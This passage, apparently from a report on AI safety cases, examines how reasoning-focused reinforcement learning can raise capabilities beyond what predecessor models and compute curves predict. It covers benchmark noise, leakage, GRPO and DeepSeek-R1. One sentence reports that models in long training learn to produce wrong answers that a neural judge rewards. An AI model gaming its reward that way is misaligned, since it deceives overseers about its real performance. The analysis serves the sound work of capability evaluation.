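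The most important limitation for safety cases is the choice of tasks. Epoch's estimates come from mathematics and multiple-choice science, and Ho and Berg point out that benchmarks tend to consist of the checkable tasks on which reasoning models do best. Hacking challenges are also checkable, so a large gain on them would not be surprising. It is harder to say what a tenfold gain on GPQA implies about a model's ability to help a novice in a laboratory.

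The estimates also describe the first step from an ordinary model to a reasoning model. A developer whose previous model was already a reasoning model needs to know what another round of reasoning training adds. Ord considers this question more important but says outsiders can hardly answer it, because released models also differ in ways unrelated to reinforcement learning. In a later newsletter, Epoch AI still lists the early gain as roughly tenfold, and adds that companies have published too little about post-training compute to establish a trend.

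### Jumps that are not real

A score can rise without any improvement in ability. The test may be too small, the questions may have been in the model's training data, or the testers may have changed how they run the test.

Small tests can produce large false gains. Suppose two models both have a true success rate of 20% and each attempts 30 tasks. The standard error of the difference between their scores is about 10 percentage points, so one could easily solve 6 tasks and the other 9 by chance. On the example's curve, that difference looks like a compute-equivalent gain of 2.4.

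The AIME, an American school mathematics competition that researchers often use to test reasoning models, has 30 problems a year. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on the 2024 problems and two other tests with 20 random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices a model makes while writing. Scores varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 to 15 percentage points. Changing the hardware moved one model's AIME score by as much as 8 points.

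They then retested published models under uniform conditions, averaging ten runs for AIME and three for MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Several research groups had applied reinforcement learning to the same small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion weights. Most of the improvements that those groups had reported did not hold up:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
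|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B (starting model) | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 84.9 ± 0.3 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 | 85.1 ± 0.8 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 | 86.6 ± 1.9 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 | 87.9 ± 1.2 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 87.8 ± 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (starting model) | 3.3 ± 3.3 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 64.6 ± 1.0 |
| Open Reasoner Zero | 19.7 ± 2.9 | 15.7 ± 2.7 | 83.9 ± 1.1 |

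The creators of the Open-RS models reported gains of 10–15% on several benchmarks, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement. They judged DeepScaleR to be the only model built on R1-Distill-1.5B that improved robustly across benchmarks.

This result is weaker evidence against reasoning training than it appears, because R1-Distill-1.5B had already learned from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. The groups were adding reinforcement learning to a model that already had much of the benefit. Reinforcement learning gave significant gains when researchers started from base models without that advantage (last two rows). Noise of this size also can't explain the 49-percentage-point improvement that Ord reports for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Mock AIME.

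A good result from a single training run may be luck, and retesting the same model does not show how much the result would change if the developer repeated the training. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a review of reinforcement learning methods, found evidence of repeated training runs in only 1 of the 15 papers on reasoning that it audited.

Leakage occurs when benchmark questions and answers end up in a model's training data. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested for it by giving models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly from the truncated text. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a benchmark released after the Qwen model, Qwen completed none of the problems word for word.

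This helps explain a strange result from earlier in 2025, when researchers improved Qwen's mathematics scores by rewarding its answers at random. Wu and colleagues argue that such training prompts the model to recall solutions it has memorised. They tested this on newly generated arithmetic problems that could not have leaked. On these problems, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, while correct rewards still raised accuracy steadily. Long arithmetic expressions are a narrow test, but the experiment is good evidence that leakage does not explain all of the gain from reinforcement learning.

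Testing on fresh problems is a simpler check. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that LIMR scored 30.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 20.7% for its starting model. The apparent gain disappeared on AIME 2025, where LIMR scored 7.8% and its starting model scored 8.7%.

Changes to the test are harder to spot, because papers often leave out the details. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu reviewed seven popular papers on reinforcement learning and found that most gave the starting model a much lower score than its developer or Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured. Possible causes included the wrong prompt format, an unsuitable temperature (the setting that controls randomness), a tight token limit, and software that failed to recognise correct answers. In quite a few cases, the trained model did worse than the starting model had done in a proper test. Chandak and colleagues compared published figures, so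 they showed that the papers' claims lacked support, but the training may still have had an effect.

Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reran well-known models with the same token budgets, prompts and versions of the tests. Several widely cited gains shrank substantially or disappeared, though Tu and colleagues still consider the training effective. They also found that models trained to reason decline to answer far less often, so part of a higher score can come from guessing more. On one set of factual questions, DeepSeek-V3 left 480 unanswered, while DeepSeek-R1 left only 81. Some of the improvement here was real, since accuracy on the questions both models attempted rose from 27.5% to 34.6%.

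A false jump caused by a poor test of the older model still undermines a predecessor argument, because the older model already had the ability and premise 1 is therefore wrong.

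## How reinforcement learning on reasoning raises scores

The first widely known gains from reasoning training came in September 2024, when OpenAI announced o1. In OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the company compared o1 with GPT-4o on competition mathematics. With one attempt per problem, GPT-4o solved 9.3% of the 2024 AIME and o1 solved 74.4%. On MATH, the score rose from 60.3% to 94.8%. (The main text gives GPT-4o 12% on AIME instead of 9.3%, which makes little difference to a gain of more than 60 points.)

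OpenAI attributed the improvement to large-scale reinforcement learning, which taught the model to make better use of its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. AIME accuracy rose smoothly with more compute for this training and with more thinking time. OpenAI also said that the constraints on scaling the method "differ substantially from those of LLM pretraining", which was a reason to doubt forecasts based on pretraining curves. But OpenAI tested o1 at its highest thinking setting and did not describe the algorithm or the amount of compute, so outsiders could not tell how much reinforcement learning, longer thinking and a better base model each contributed.

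*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two reasoning models that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, built on the same base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's only post-training was reinforcement learning, while DeepSeek-R1 went through several more stages. DeepSeek had also given the base model conventional post-training to make its ordinary chat model, DeepSeek-V3. All three models therefore have the same pretraining compute, so pretraining compute can't explain any difference between their scores.

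### One step of the training

The algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Each training step uses 32 questions and has four parts:

1. The model writes 16 answers to each question, with some randomness so that they differ.
2. A program gives each answer a reward.
3. The algorithm compares each reward with the others for the same question. The result is the answer's "advantage".
4. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

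The reward has two parts. The accuracy reward depends only on the final answer, which a program checks by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution or by running the model's code on test cases. The model earns the format reward by putting its reasoning and final answer between the correct markers. Neither part depends on whether the reasoning is sound. Guo and colleagues chose not to use another neural network to judge reasoning tasks, because a model in long training tends to find wrong answers that such a judge scores highly.

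For the reward *r*ᵢ of answer *i*, the advantage is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*₁, …, *r*₁₆)) / std(*r*₁, …, *r*₁₆)

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1, while the other 12 earn 0. If all 16 follow the format, the format reward adds the same amount to each and cancels out. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58.

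The rarer a correct answer is in its group, the larger its advantage, which is +3.87 when only one answer in 16 is correct. If all 16 are wrong or all are right, their scores don't differ, so the question contributes nothing to training. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time produces at least one correct answer in about 15% of groups, and one that solves it 0.1% of the time does so in fewer than 2%. The method therefore needs a base model that already succeeds sometimes. In DeepSeek's early experiments, models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights made no meaningful progress on AIME and tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer.

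For each answer, the algorithm then tries to maximise

min(*ρA*, clip(*ρ*, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*) × *A*) − *βD*

Here *ρ* is the answer's probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced it. Clipping removes the incentive to push *ρ* beyond the limits that *ε* sets, which restricts how much a single batch of answers can change the model. In the first reinforcement-learning stage of DeepSeek-R1, Guo and colleagues set *ε* to 10, a loose limit that let the probability of a good answer grow elevenfold before clipping took effect. The lower limit was −9, which a ratio of probabilities can never reach, so clipping did not restrict how far the probability of a bad answer could fall.

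The last term penalizes drift. *D* is zero when the model and a reference copy of it give an answer the same probability, and it grows as the two probabilities diverge. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the weight *β* was only 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps. The penalty therefore slows the model's drift but does not keep it close to the base model.

An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), needs a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict the reward from a partial answer. This prediction is difficult when the model may later retract what it has written. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which reduces the memory and compute needed for long training runs.

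For reasoning training, Guo and colleagues list 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming problems, 15,000 logic puzzles and 22,000 multiple-choice science questions. About 17,000 of the science questions were in chemistry or biology, the subjects that matter for inability arguments about chemical and biological weapons. Answering multiple-choice questions is very different from laboratory work, but a developer cannot assume that reasoning training has no effect on a model's ability in these subjects.

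### What happened to DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Over 10,400 training steps, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, according to the revised version of the paper; the first version gave a final score of 71.0%. With majority voting over 16 answers, accuracy reached 86.7%.

The starting score of 15.6% exaggerates the jump in one respect, because it comes from a base model without any post-training, which no developer would use as the predecessor in a safety case. DeepSeek-V3, which scored 39.2%, is the fairer comparison.

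| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 36.2 | 50.0 | 65.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 42.0 | 43.2 | 49.2 |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 49.6 | 12.2 | 53.3 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 86.1 | 46.6 | 83.3 |

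The AIME gain from DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1-Zero is 1.70 in log-odds. In the earlier worked example on hacking tasks, which used invented numbers, an unexplained gain of 0.87 took a model over the danger threshold. Gains in mathematics may not carry over to hacking, but a shift of 1.70 would use up most margins that a developer might leave.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero improved unevenly, however. It was hardly better than DeepSeek-V3 at repairing software, and much worse at editing code and following instructions. Guo and colleagues explain that they had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because checking each answer takes so long, and they expected later versions to do better. The gain on a task depends partly on whether the developer has rewarded the model on similar tasks, so a developer can't correct the old curve by adding one fixed amount for reasoning training.

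Some of the weaknesses were also easy to repair. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's output mixed Chinese and English and was hard to read, so the company started DeepSeek-R1's training with a few thousand readable examples, followed by reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples and more reinforcement learning. These steps raised the instruction-following score from 46.6% to 83.3% but added only two points on AIME. An evaluator who judged DeepSeek-R1-Zero harmless because it was bad at following instructions would have relied on a weakness that a little more training removed.

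The largest gains were on hard problems. On MATH, accuracy on the easier problems soon reached 90–95% and stayed there, while accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90%. The model's answers grew longer during training, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. Nobody had given the model examples of checking its own work. Answers that included such checks were presumably correct more often, so the algorithm made the model more likely to produce answers of that kind.

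Progress also depended on the maximum answer length. DeepSeek at first limited each answer to 32,768 tokens, then raised the limit to 65,536 at step 8,200. Accuracy and answer length both jumped at that point. A likely explanation is that answers cut off at the limit had no final result to reward, so the old limit had discouraged longer reasoning. A trend fitted to the first 8,000 steps would probably have underestimated the final score, even though the base model and the algorithm stayed the same.

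Leaked test questions are a poor explanation for the jump, although the base model's training data run to July 2024, after that year's AIME, and so could include its questions. DeepSeek removed texts that shared ten-word sequences with test questions, about six million of them in mathematics alone, but Guo and colleagues concede that this would miss paraphrases. They therefore also tested the models on problems from the 2025 AIME, which took place after training. DeepSeek-R1 solved 75% of them and DeepSeek-V3 solved 22%. This comparison covers only 15 problems, but the gap is wider than on the 2024 test.

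Outsiders could not simply repeat the experiment because, as Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) note in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek had not released its training data or full configuration. The paper also describes many replication attempts, some of which reached comparable performance with similar methods and open data. Many of these groups trained on DeepSeek-R1's own outputs, though, so their success is partly evidence about distillation. The better independent evidence for reinforcement learning comes from Hochlehnert and colleagues, whose retesting confirmed large gains in models that started from an ordinary base model.

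### A control with a model older than o1

Another objection is that the base model may already have learnt to reason from other companies' models. Guo and colleagues admit that some web pages in its pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. If the data included transcripts from o1, some of the apparent benefit of reinforcement learning would actually come from distillation.

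To test this, they applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from August 2024. OpenAI announced o1 a month later, so the Qwen model cannot have been trained on o1's reasoning. After about 10,000 updates, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the version with conventional post-training. On AIME 2025, the scores were 18.1% and 4.6%.

The control shows that reinforcement learning can produce a large gain without any transcripts from a reasoning model, but it is weaker evidence about how much such transcripts helped DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The Qwen model gained 14 points on AIME 2024, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero gained 39 over DeepSeek-V3. Part of that difference comes from measuring in percentage points, since the gains in log-odds are closer, at 1.21 and 1.70. The rest could come from the model's size as easily as from anything in its pretraining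 data. The control also leaves open whether training creates an ability or brings out one that the base model already had.

The base model was ordinary, which matters for a predecessor argument. Qwen2-Math-7B was small, anyone could download it, and its developer had released it before the public knew that this kind of training worked. Anyone making an inability argument about it in August 2024 would have had to anticipate a technique that no outsider had seen.

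### How much compute the training took

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours, or 101,000 GPU-hours. This cost $202,000 at the $2 per GPU-hour that Guo and colleagues assume. Creating the fine-tuning data and training DeepSeek-R1 brought the total to 147,000 GPU-hours and $294,000. The total excludes preliminary experiments on a smaller model and the pretraining of the base model.

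To compare this with pretraining, it is easiest to count FLOP. DeepSeek-V3-Base read 14.8 trillion tokens in pretraining. It has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 FLOP per active weight per token, which gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

For reinforcement learning, 10,400 steps with 512 answers each make 5.3 million answers. If every answer had run to the length limit, the model would have written about 211 billion tokens. Each token takes roughly 2 FLOP per active weight to write, 2 to compare with the reference copy and 6 to learn from. The number of weights cancels out of the ratio:

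(211 billion × 10) / (14.8 trillion × 6) ≈ 2.4%.

This figure is rough. It omits the extra computation that very long texts need, but it assumes that every answer was the maximum length, when most were much shorter. The share of chip time would be higher than the share of FLOP, because chips are less efficient when generating text one token at a time.

Even if the true figure were twice as high, a developer comparing DeepSeek-R1-Zero with DeepSeek-V3 could truthfully report that training compute had barely changed. The slope from the worked example predicts a gain of 0.014 in log-odds from 2.4% more compute. The actual gain on AIME was more than 100 times as large.

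### From a small extra to a large share

Such a small share was normal at the time. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), developers until recently spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. From around September 2024, tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. Developers tripled post-training first because it started at about 1% of the budget, so tripling it added little to total compute.

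This is how Epoch AI explains why GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. It supposes, as an illustration, that GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training would give equal performance. These are round numbers based on the uncertain estimate that reasoning training is worth roughly ten times the pretraining compute. In this example, the total budget falls by about 90% with no loss of performance, while the share spent on post-training rises from 1% to 9%.

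OpenAI could in principle have given GPT-4.5 the same post-training, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the compute for experiments and the training tasks for such a large model. Competition made the delay more damaging. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI's Josh You says he believes OpenAI regarded GPT-4.5 as worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models, and saw this as a disaster. Earlier GPT models had each used about 100 times as much compute as the one before. GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining to continue that pattern.

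These are all outside estimates, and they cover only the final training run. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* cites media reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to training runs or serving users. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included. A developer that reported only the final run would leave out the compute used for the research that made the run so efficient.

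Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would go from 1% of pretraining compute to matching it in eight months, and after that it could grow only as fast as total training compute. In September 2025 Epoch AI therefore expected the rapid growth to last not much more than a year, and expected GPT-6 to need more training compute than GPT-4.5. It also thought that a shortage of training environments, the tasks and automatic checks that reinforcement learning needs, might slow the growth. By January 2026 startups were specialising in these environments. Epoch AI interviewed people from several of them, and from AI developers, for an article listed in its *AI software progress*.

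Companies publish too little to show how large the share has become since then. The best recent evidence on what the share should be comes from *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, which tested different ways of splitting a training budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The researchers pretrained much smaller models on human chess games, then rewarded them for solving chess puzzles. For a model with 20 million weights, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. Those percentages can't be assumed to hold for commercial language models, but the upward trend matches what developers have been doing.

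### Counting all of the compute

A natural repair is to replace pretraining compute in premises 2 and 3 with total training compute. It helps only once reinforcement learning has become expensive. Suppose a developer increases reinforcement learning tenfold and leaves pretraining alone:

| Share of reinforcement learning before | Growth in total compute |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09× |
| 10% | 1.9× |
| 33% | 4× |
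| 50% | 5.5× |

A rule that requires a new assessment after a fourfold increase in total raw compute would catch this change only if reinforcement learning already made up a third of the total. It would have missed the first generation of reasoning models. Epoch AI estimates that most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times as much training compute as GPT-4. A developer following such a rule could have gone from GPT-4 to o3 without a new assessment. Developers' actual rules used effective compute, but that measure did not help where it was based on a pretrained model.

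GPT-5 is an even harder case for a curve in total compute. It probably used less total compute than GPT-4.5, so the curve would have predicted a decline, yet GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks such as coding and search. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI built GPT-5 on a smaller model, so the simplest form of the predecessor argument, that a smaller model must be weaker, would also give the wrong answer.

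Adding the two kinds of compute together assumes that one FLOP is worth the same in either. The chess experiments suggest a different relationship. Over the range that the researchers tested, the score after reinforcement learning followed

score = *R* + *B* × log₁₀(*C*_RL / *C*_ref)

where *C*_RL is the compute for reinforcement learning, *C*_ref is a fixed reference amount and *R* is the score at that amount. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds *B* to the score. But *B* itself was larger for models that had read more text in pretraining, or in this case more chess games. The researchers found the same tendency in a language model with a billion weights that they trained on mathematics. If it holds for larger models, a developer who measures the benefit of reinforcement learning on a predecessor will underestimate it for a successor with more pretraining.

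The same experiments also support a limited version of premise 2. When the amount of reinforcement learning was fixed, a model's pretraining loss predicted its final score well. A developer who repeats the same reinforcement learning on a slightly larger base model therefore has some reason to expect a slightly better result.

The newsletter writer tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, fitted a curve to Meta's Llama 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion weights, and used it to predict how much better GPT-4.5 should be than GPT-4 with about ten times the pretraining compute. GPT-4.5 did as well as predicted, or slightly better. Applying a curve from one company's models to another's is risky, but the result suggests that pretraining had not stopped working.

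The amount of reinforcement learning on reasoning had changed. The models behind the older curves had none, or too little to matter, so nobody could estimate its effect from them. This is what Barrett and colleagues call an undercutting defeater. The evidence from the predecessor may be sound, but premise 2 no longer connects it to the new model.

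## Whether reinforcement learning adds ability or uncovers it

When a model fails a test but passes after reinforcement learning, as happened with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the base model may already have had the ability and used it unreliably, or the training may have created it. Which of these happened determines which premise of a predecessor argument fails. If the base model already had the ability, the predecessor's test missed it and premise 1 is false. If training created the ability, the test was right but premise 2 is false, because pretraining compute does not explain the difference between the two models.

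The remedies also differ. A developer who suspects a test missed something can test the predecessor more thoroughly, with better prompts, more attempts or fine-tuning. If the ability is new, no test of the predecessor could have found it, so the developer has to test the new model.

### What a failing score can hide

Most research on this question uses pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, then

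pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of solving a task on each attempt. An evaluator who allows one attempt will almost certainly record a failure, but over 64 attempts the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.98⁶⁴, or about 73%. Someone who can recognise a successful attempt can select it, and reinforcement learning can make such attempts more common. The low single-attempt score therefore misses an ability that either selection or reinforcement learning could bring out.

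An average score over many tasks hides even more. A model that scores 2% on a set of 100 tasks may have a 2% chance on each, or it may always solve two of them and never solve the rest. Its pass@64 is 73% in the first case and 2% in the second. To tell these apart, evaluators have to attempt every task many times. If they make *n* attempts and *c* succeed, the standard estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

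where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no success.

### Evidence that training uncovers ability

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models of 7 to 32 billion weights with versions trained with reinforcement learning, using the same prompts and up to 1,024 samples per problem. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts. This happened in mathematics, programming and problems with images.

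In one experiment they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the success rate on a single attempt but slightly reduced the number of problems the model could solve at all. On AIME 2024, a similar trained model solved 19 of the 30 problems at least once, and its base model solved all of those and four more. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved 19 of those.

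With so many attempts, a model could reach some correct answers by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore removed problems that a model could guess without reasoning, which left 18. They then read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to seven of the hardest. One case was ambiguous, but the model had solved five of the other six by valid reasoning at least once. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because passing a full set of software tests that way is nearly impossible.

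Later work found the same pattern with ordinary reinforcement learning. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained five models and found that pass@256 changed by an average of −0.5 percentage points. They attribute this to the hardest problems, where the model most needs a new method but every attempt tends to fail, so GRPO has nothing to learn from.

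A theoretical argument also supports a ceiling. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites earlier work showing that a model which learns only from its own answers cannot come to favour an answer whose probability is zero. In practice this rules out very little, since a language model gives almost any string of tokens some tiny probability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution, given an astronomical number of attempts. The claim that a base model "already" has an ability therefore means little without a stated number of attempts.

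The training runs in their study were also short. The table stops at 450 steps, whereas DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400. Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model trained for much longer would overtake the base model, and they expect that training a model through many turns of interaction with an environment might produce new abilities.

### Evidence that training adds ability

Prolonged training seems to add ability on some tasks. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that in a project called ProRL, long runs kept increasing the range of problems a model could solve in some difficult coding tasks and in tasks unlike its training data, but progress plateaued on other tasks. Length may matter because, according to work the survey cites, early training exploits solutions the model already produces often, while later training can raise the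 probability of rare solutions that earn a high reward.

Studies of commercial-style models can't settle the question, because nobody knows exactly what was in the pretraining data. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this problem by generating all of the data themselves. They pretrained models with 100 million weights on arithmetic word problems that needed 2 to 10 operations, then applied reinforcement learning to problems of various lengths. An answer counted as correct only if every step was right, so a model got no credit for guessing the final answer.

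On problems within the pretraining range, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128, which is what Yue and colleagues had found. But training on longer problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, raised pass@128 by up to 42%. It also helped on problems of 15 to 20 operations, where the base model's pass@128 had been close to zero. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning adds ability when pretraining has left room for improvement and the training problems are hard but not out of reach.

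They also tested whether reasoning carries over to an unfamiliar setting, such as from problems about zoos to problems about schools. It did not carry over when the new setting made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data. When the new setting made up 1%, even if only as very simple problems, reinforcement learning extended the skill to problems there that required 20 operations. If larger models behave similarly, a small amount of pretraining text about a dangerous subject could be enough for later training to build on.

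These are tiny models solving artificial problems, so the 42% is a poor guide to the size of the effect in a commercial model. But the experiment does offer a good explanation of the conflicting results. School and competition mathematics is plentiful on the internet, so Yue and colleagues mostly tested models on material that pretraining had covered. Complete records of successful cyberattacks are presumably much rarer, though the skills for each step are common. A developer should therefore be cautious about applying the reassuring mathematics results to hacking.

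Training can produce a new ability by making skills the model already has more reliable. If a base model gets each step of a 20-step task right 60% of the time, it completes the whole task about once in 27,000 attempts, and the chance of even one success in 256 attempts is less than 1%. If training raises reliability to 95% per step, the model succeeds on 36% of attempts. It had every skill beforehand, but no practical test of the whole task would have found the ability. For a safety case this counts as a failure of premise 2, although tests of the separate steps might have given some warning.

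*Primitives and Paths* (2026) similarly distinguishes having the component skills from being able to produce a complete solution. In its synthetic experiments, reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final outcome improved models that sometimes reached a complete solution. Models that had the component skills but never reached a complete solution first needed examples of how to combine them.

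Tasks that involve tools give more support to the view that reinforcement learning adds ability. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai and Shao (2026) varied both the number of attempts and the number of rounds of interaction an agent could have with its environment. The trained agent's lead over the base model grew with the number of attempts, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues saw in mathematics. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports the same contrast. One plausible reason is that an agent's later steps depend on what it has learnt from earlier ones, so a model that uses this information badly may fail in the same way on every attempt.

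*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues against crediting reinforcement learning with abilities that also depend on search, interaction or new information. This is a reasonable point about causes, but it does little to support a developer's inability argument, because if the new model will have those resources in use, its ability is new whichever part of the system produced it.

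### What training changes inside a model

Two studies from 2026 compared trained models with their starting points, and both found a mixture. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* used chess. Because a chess position has a limited number of legal moves, the researchers could estimate the probability a model gave to each one before and after reinforcement learning, averaging over 128 samples of its reasoning.

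If training only sharpened the model's existing preferences, the new probability of each move would be proportional to the old one raised to a fixed power above 1, so the most likely moves would gain probability and the rest would lose it. This formula fit the data only moderately well. On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it more often raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move. This may be why pass@16 stayed nearly flat in the larger models while pass@1 rose. Using extra compute for pretraining often improved pass@16 more than using the same amount for reinforcement learning.

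The 5% cut-off makes these discoveries look more dramatic than they are. A move with a 4% probability would turn up at least once in 16 attempts about half the time, so an evaluator could find it by sampling. But if a puzzle needs three such moves in a row, the chance of playing all three is 0.0064%, and sampling would almost never find the solution.

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, examined a model's internal activity instead. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into "features", each of which responds to a recognisable kind of text. Autoencoders trained separately on different versions of a model produce features that do not match, so Du and colleagues trained a single autoencoder on activity pooled from the base model and all its later versions. They then kept it fixed to follow the same features through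 training.

Du and colleagues mainly studied a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. The features that grew most were those that responded to arithmetic operators, mathematical formatting and breaks between steps. About 86% of the total growth took place in the first 50 training steps. The researchers marked each answer both strictly, requiring the prescribed format, and leniently, ignoring it. Over a short training run, strict accuracy rose from 5.0% to 17.5%, but lenient accuracy rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%. Most of the apparent jump came from the model learning to present answers it could already work out. Amplifying the same features in the base model by hand, without reinforcement learning, raised strict accuracy to 19.2%.

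A further 2,000 steps made a more substantial difference, raising lenient accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% and the share of answers in the right format from 10.8% to 98.3%. The published percentages suggest a test of about 120 problems. On a test that size, an 11-point gain is a little under two standard errors, so the size of the reasoning gain is uncertain.

Du and colleagues also took 29 school mathematics problems that a base model had failed on its most likely answer and that the trained model solved. Given 64 attempts, the base model solved all 29. This supports the "uncovering" position only for easy problems, since the base model already succeeded on 23.5% of single attempts. A comparison with prompting shows how the answer can change with difficulty:

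| Condition | GSM8K (school problems) | MATH-500 (competition problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.6% | 36.0% |
| Base model with worked examples in the prompt | 74.8% | 45.2% |
| After reinforcement learning | 76.0% | 61.4% |

On the school problems, a few examples in the prompt gave nearly all of the benefit of training, so an evaluator who left out the examples would have run a bad test and accepted a false premise 1. On the competition problems, the examples gave only about a third of the benefit. The remaining gain could still come from an ability that more attempts would have revealed, but better prompting did not reveal it.

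### Repeated attempts as an upper bound

Given these results, a developer might try to rescue the predecessor argument by treating the predecessor's pass@k, at some large *k* such as 256, as an upper bound on its successor's success rate. If the predecessor fails a dangerous task 256 times in a row, the developer would assume that its successor will fail too.

The rule would have held in the experiment with 821 mathematics problems, where the bound from the base model was 69.1% and the trained model scored at most 28.3% on one attempt. But the bound is so loose that, with a danger threshold of 40%, the developer would have had to treat a model that scored 28.3% as dangerous. In the earlier worked example, the predecessor solved 20% of the hacking tasks. If it had a 20% chance on each task, its pass@256 would be almost 100% and the rule would be useless. The rule would help only if the predecessor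 failed most of the tasks on every attempt.

The bound also depends on users giving the new model only one attempt. If they can make 256 attempts, the developer has to compare pass@256 for both models, and the margin almost disappears. On MATH-500, models trained with the six algorithms that Yue and colleagues tested scored between 96.4% and 97.4%, compared with 96.2% for the base model.

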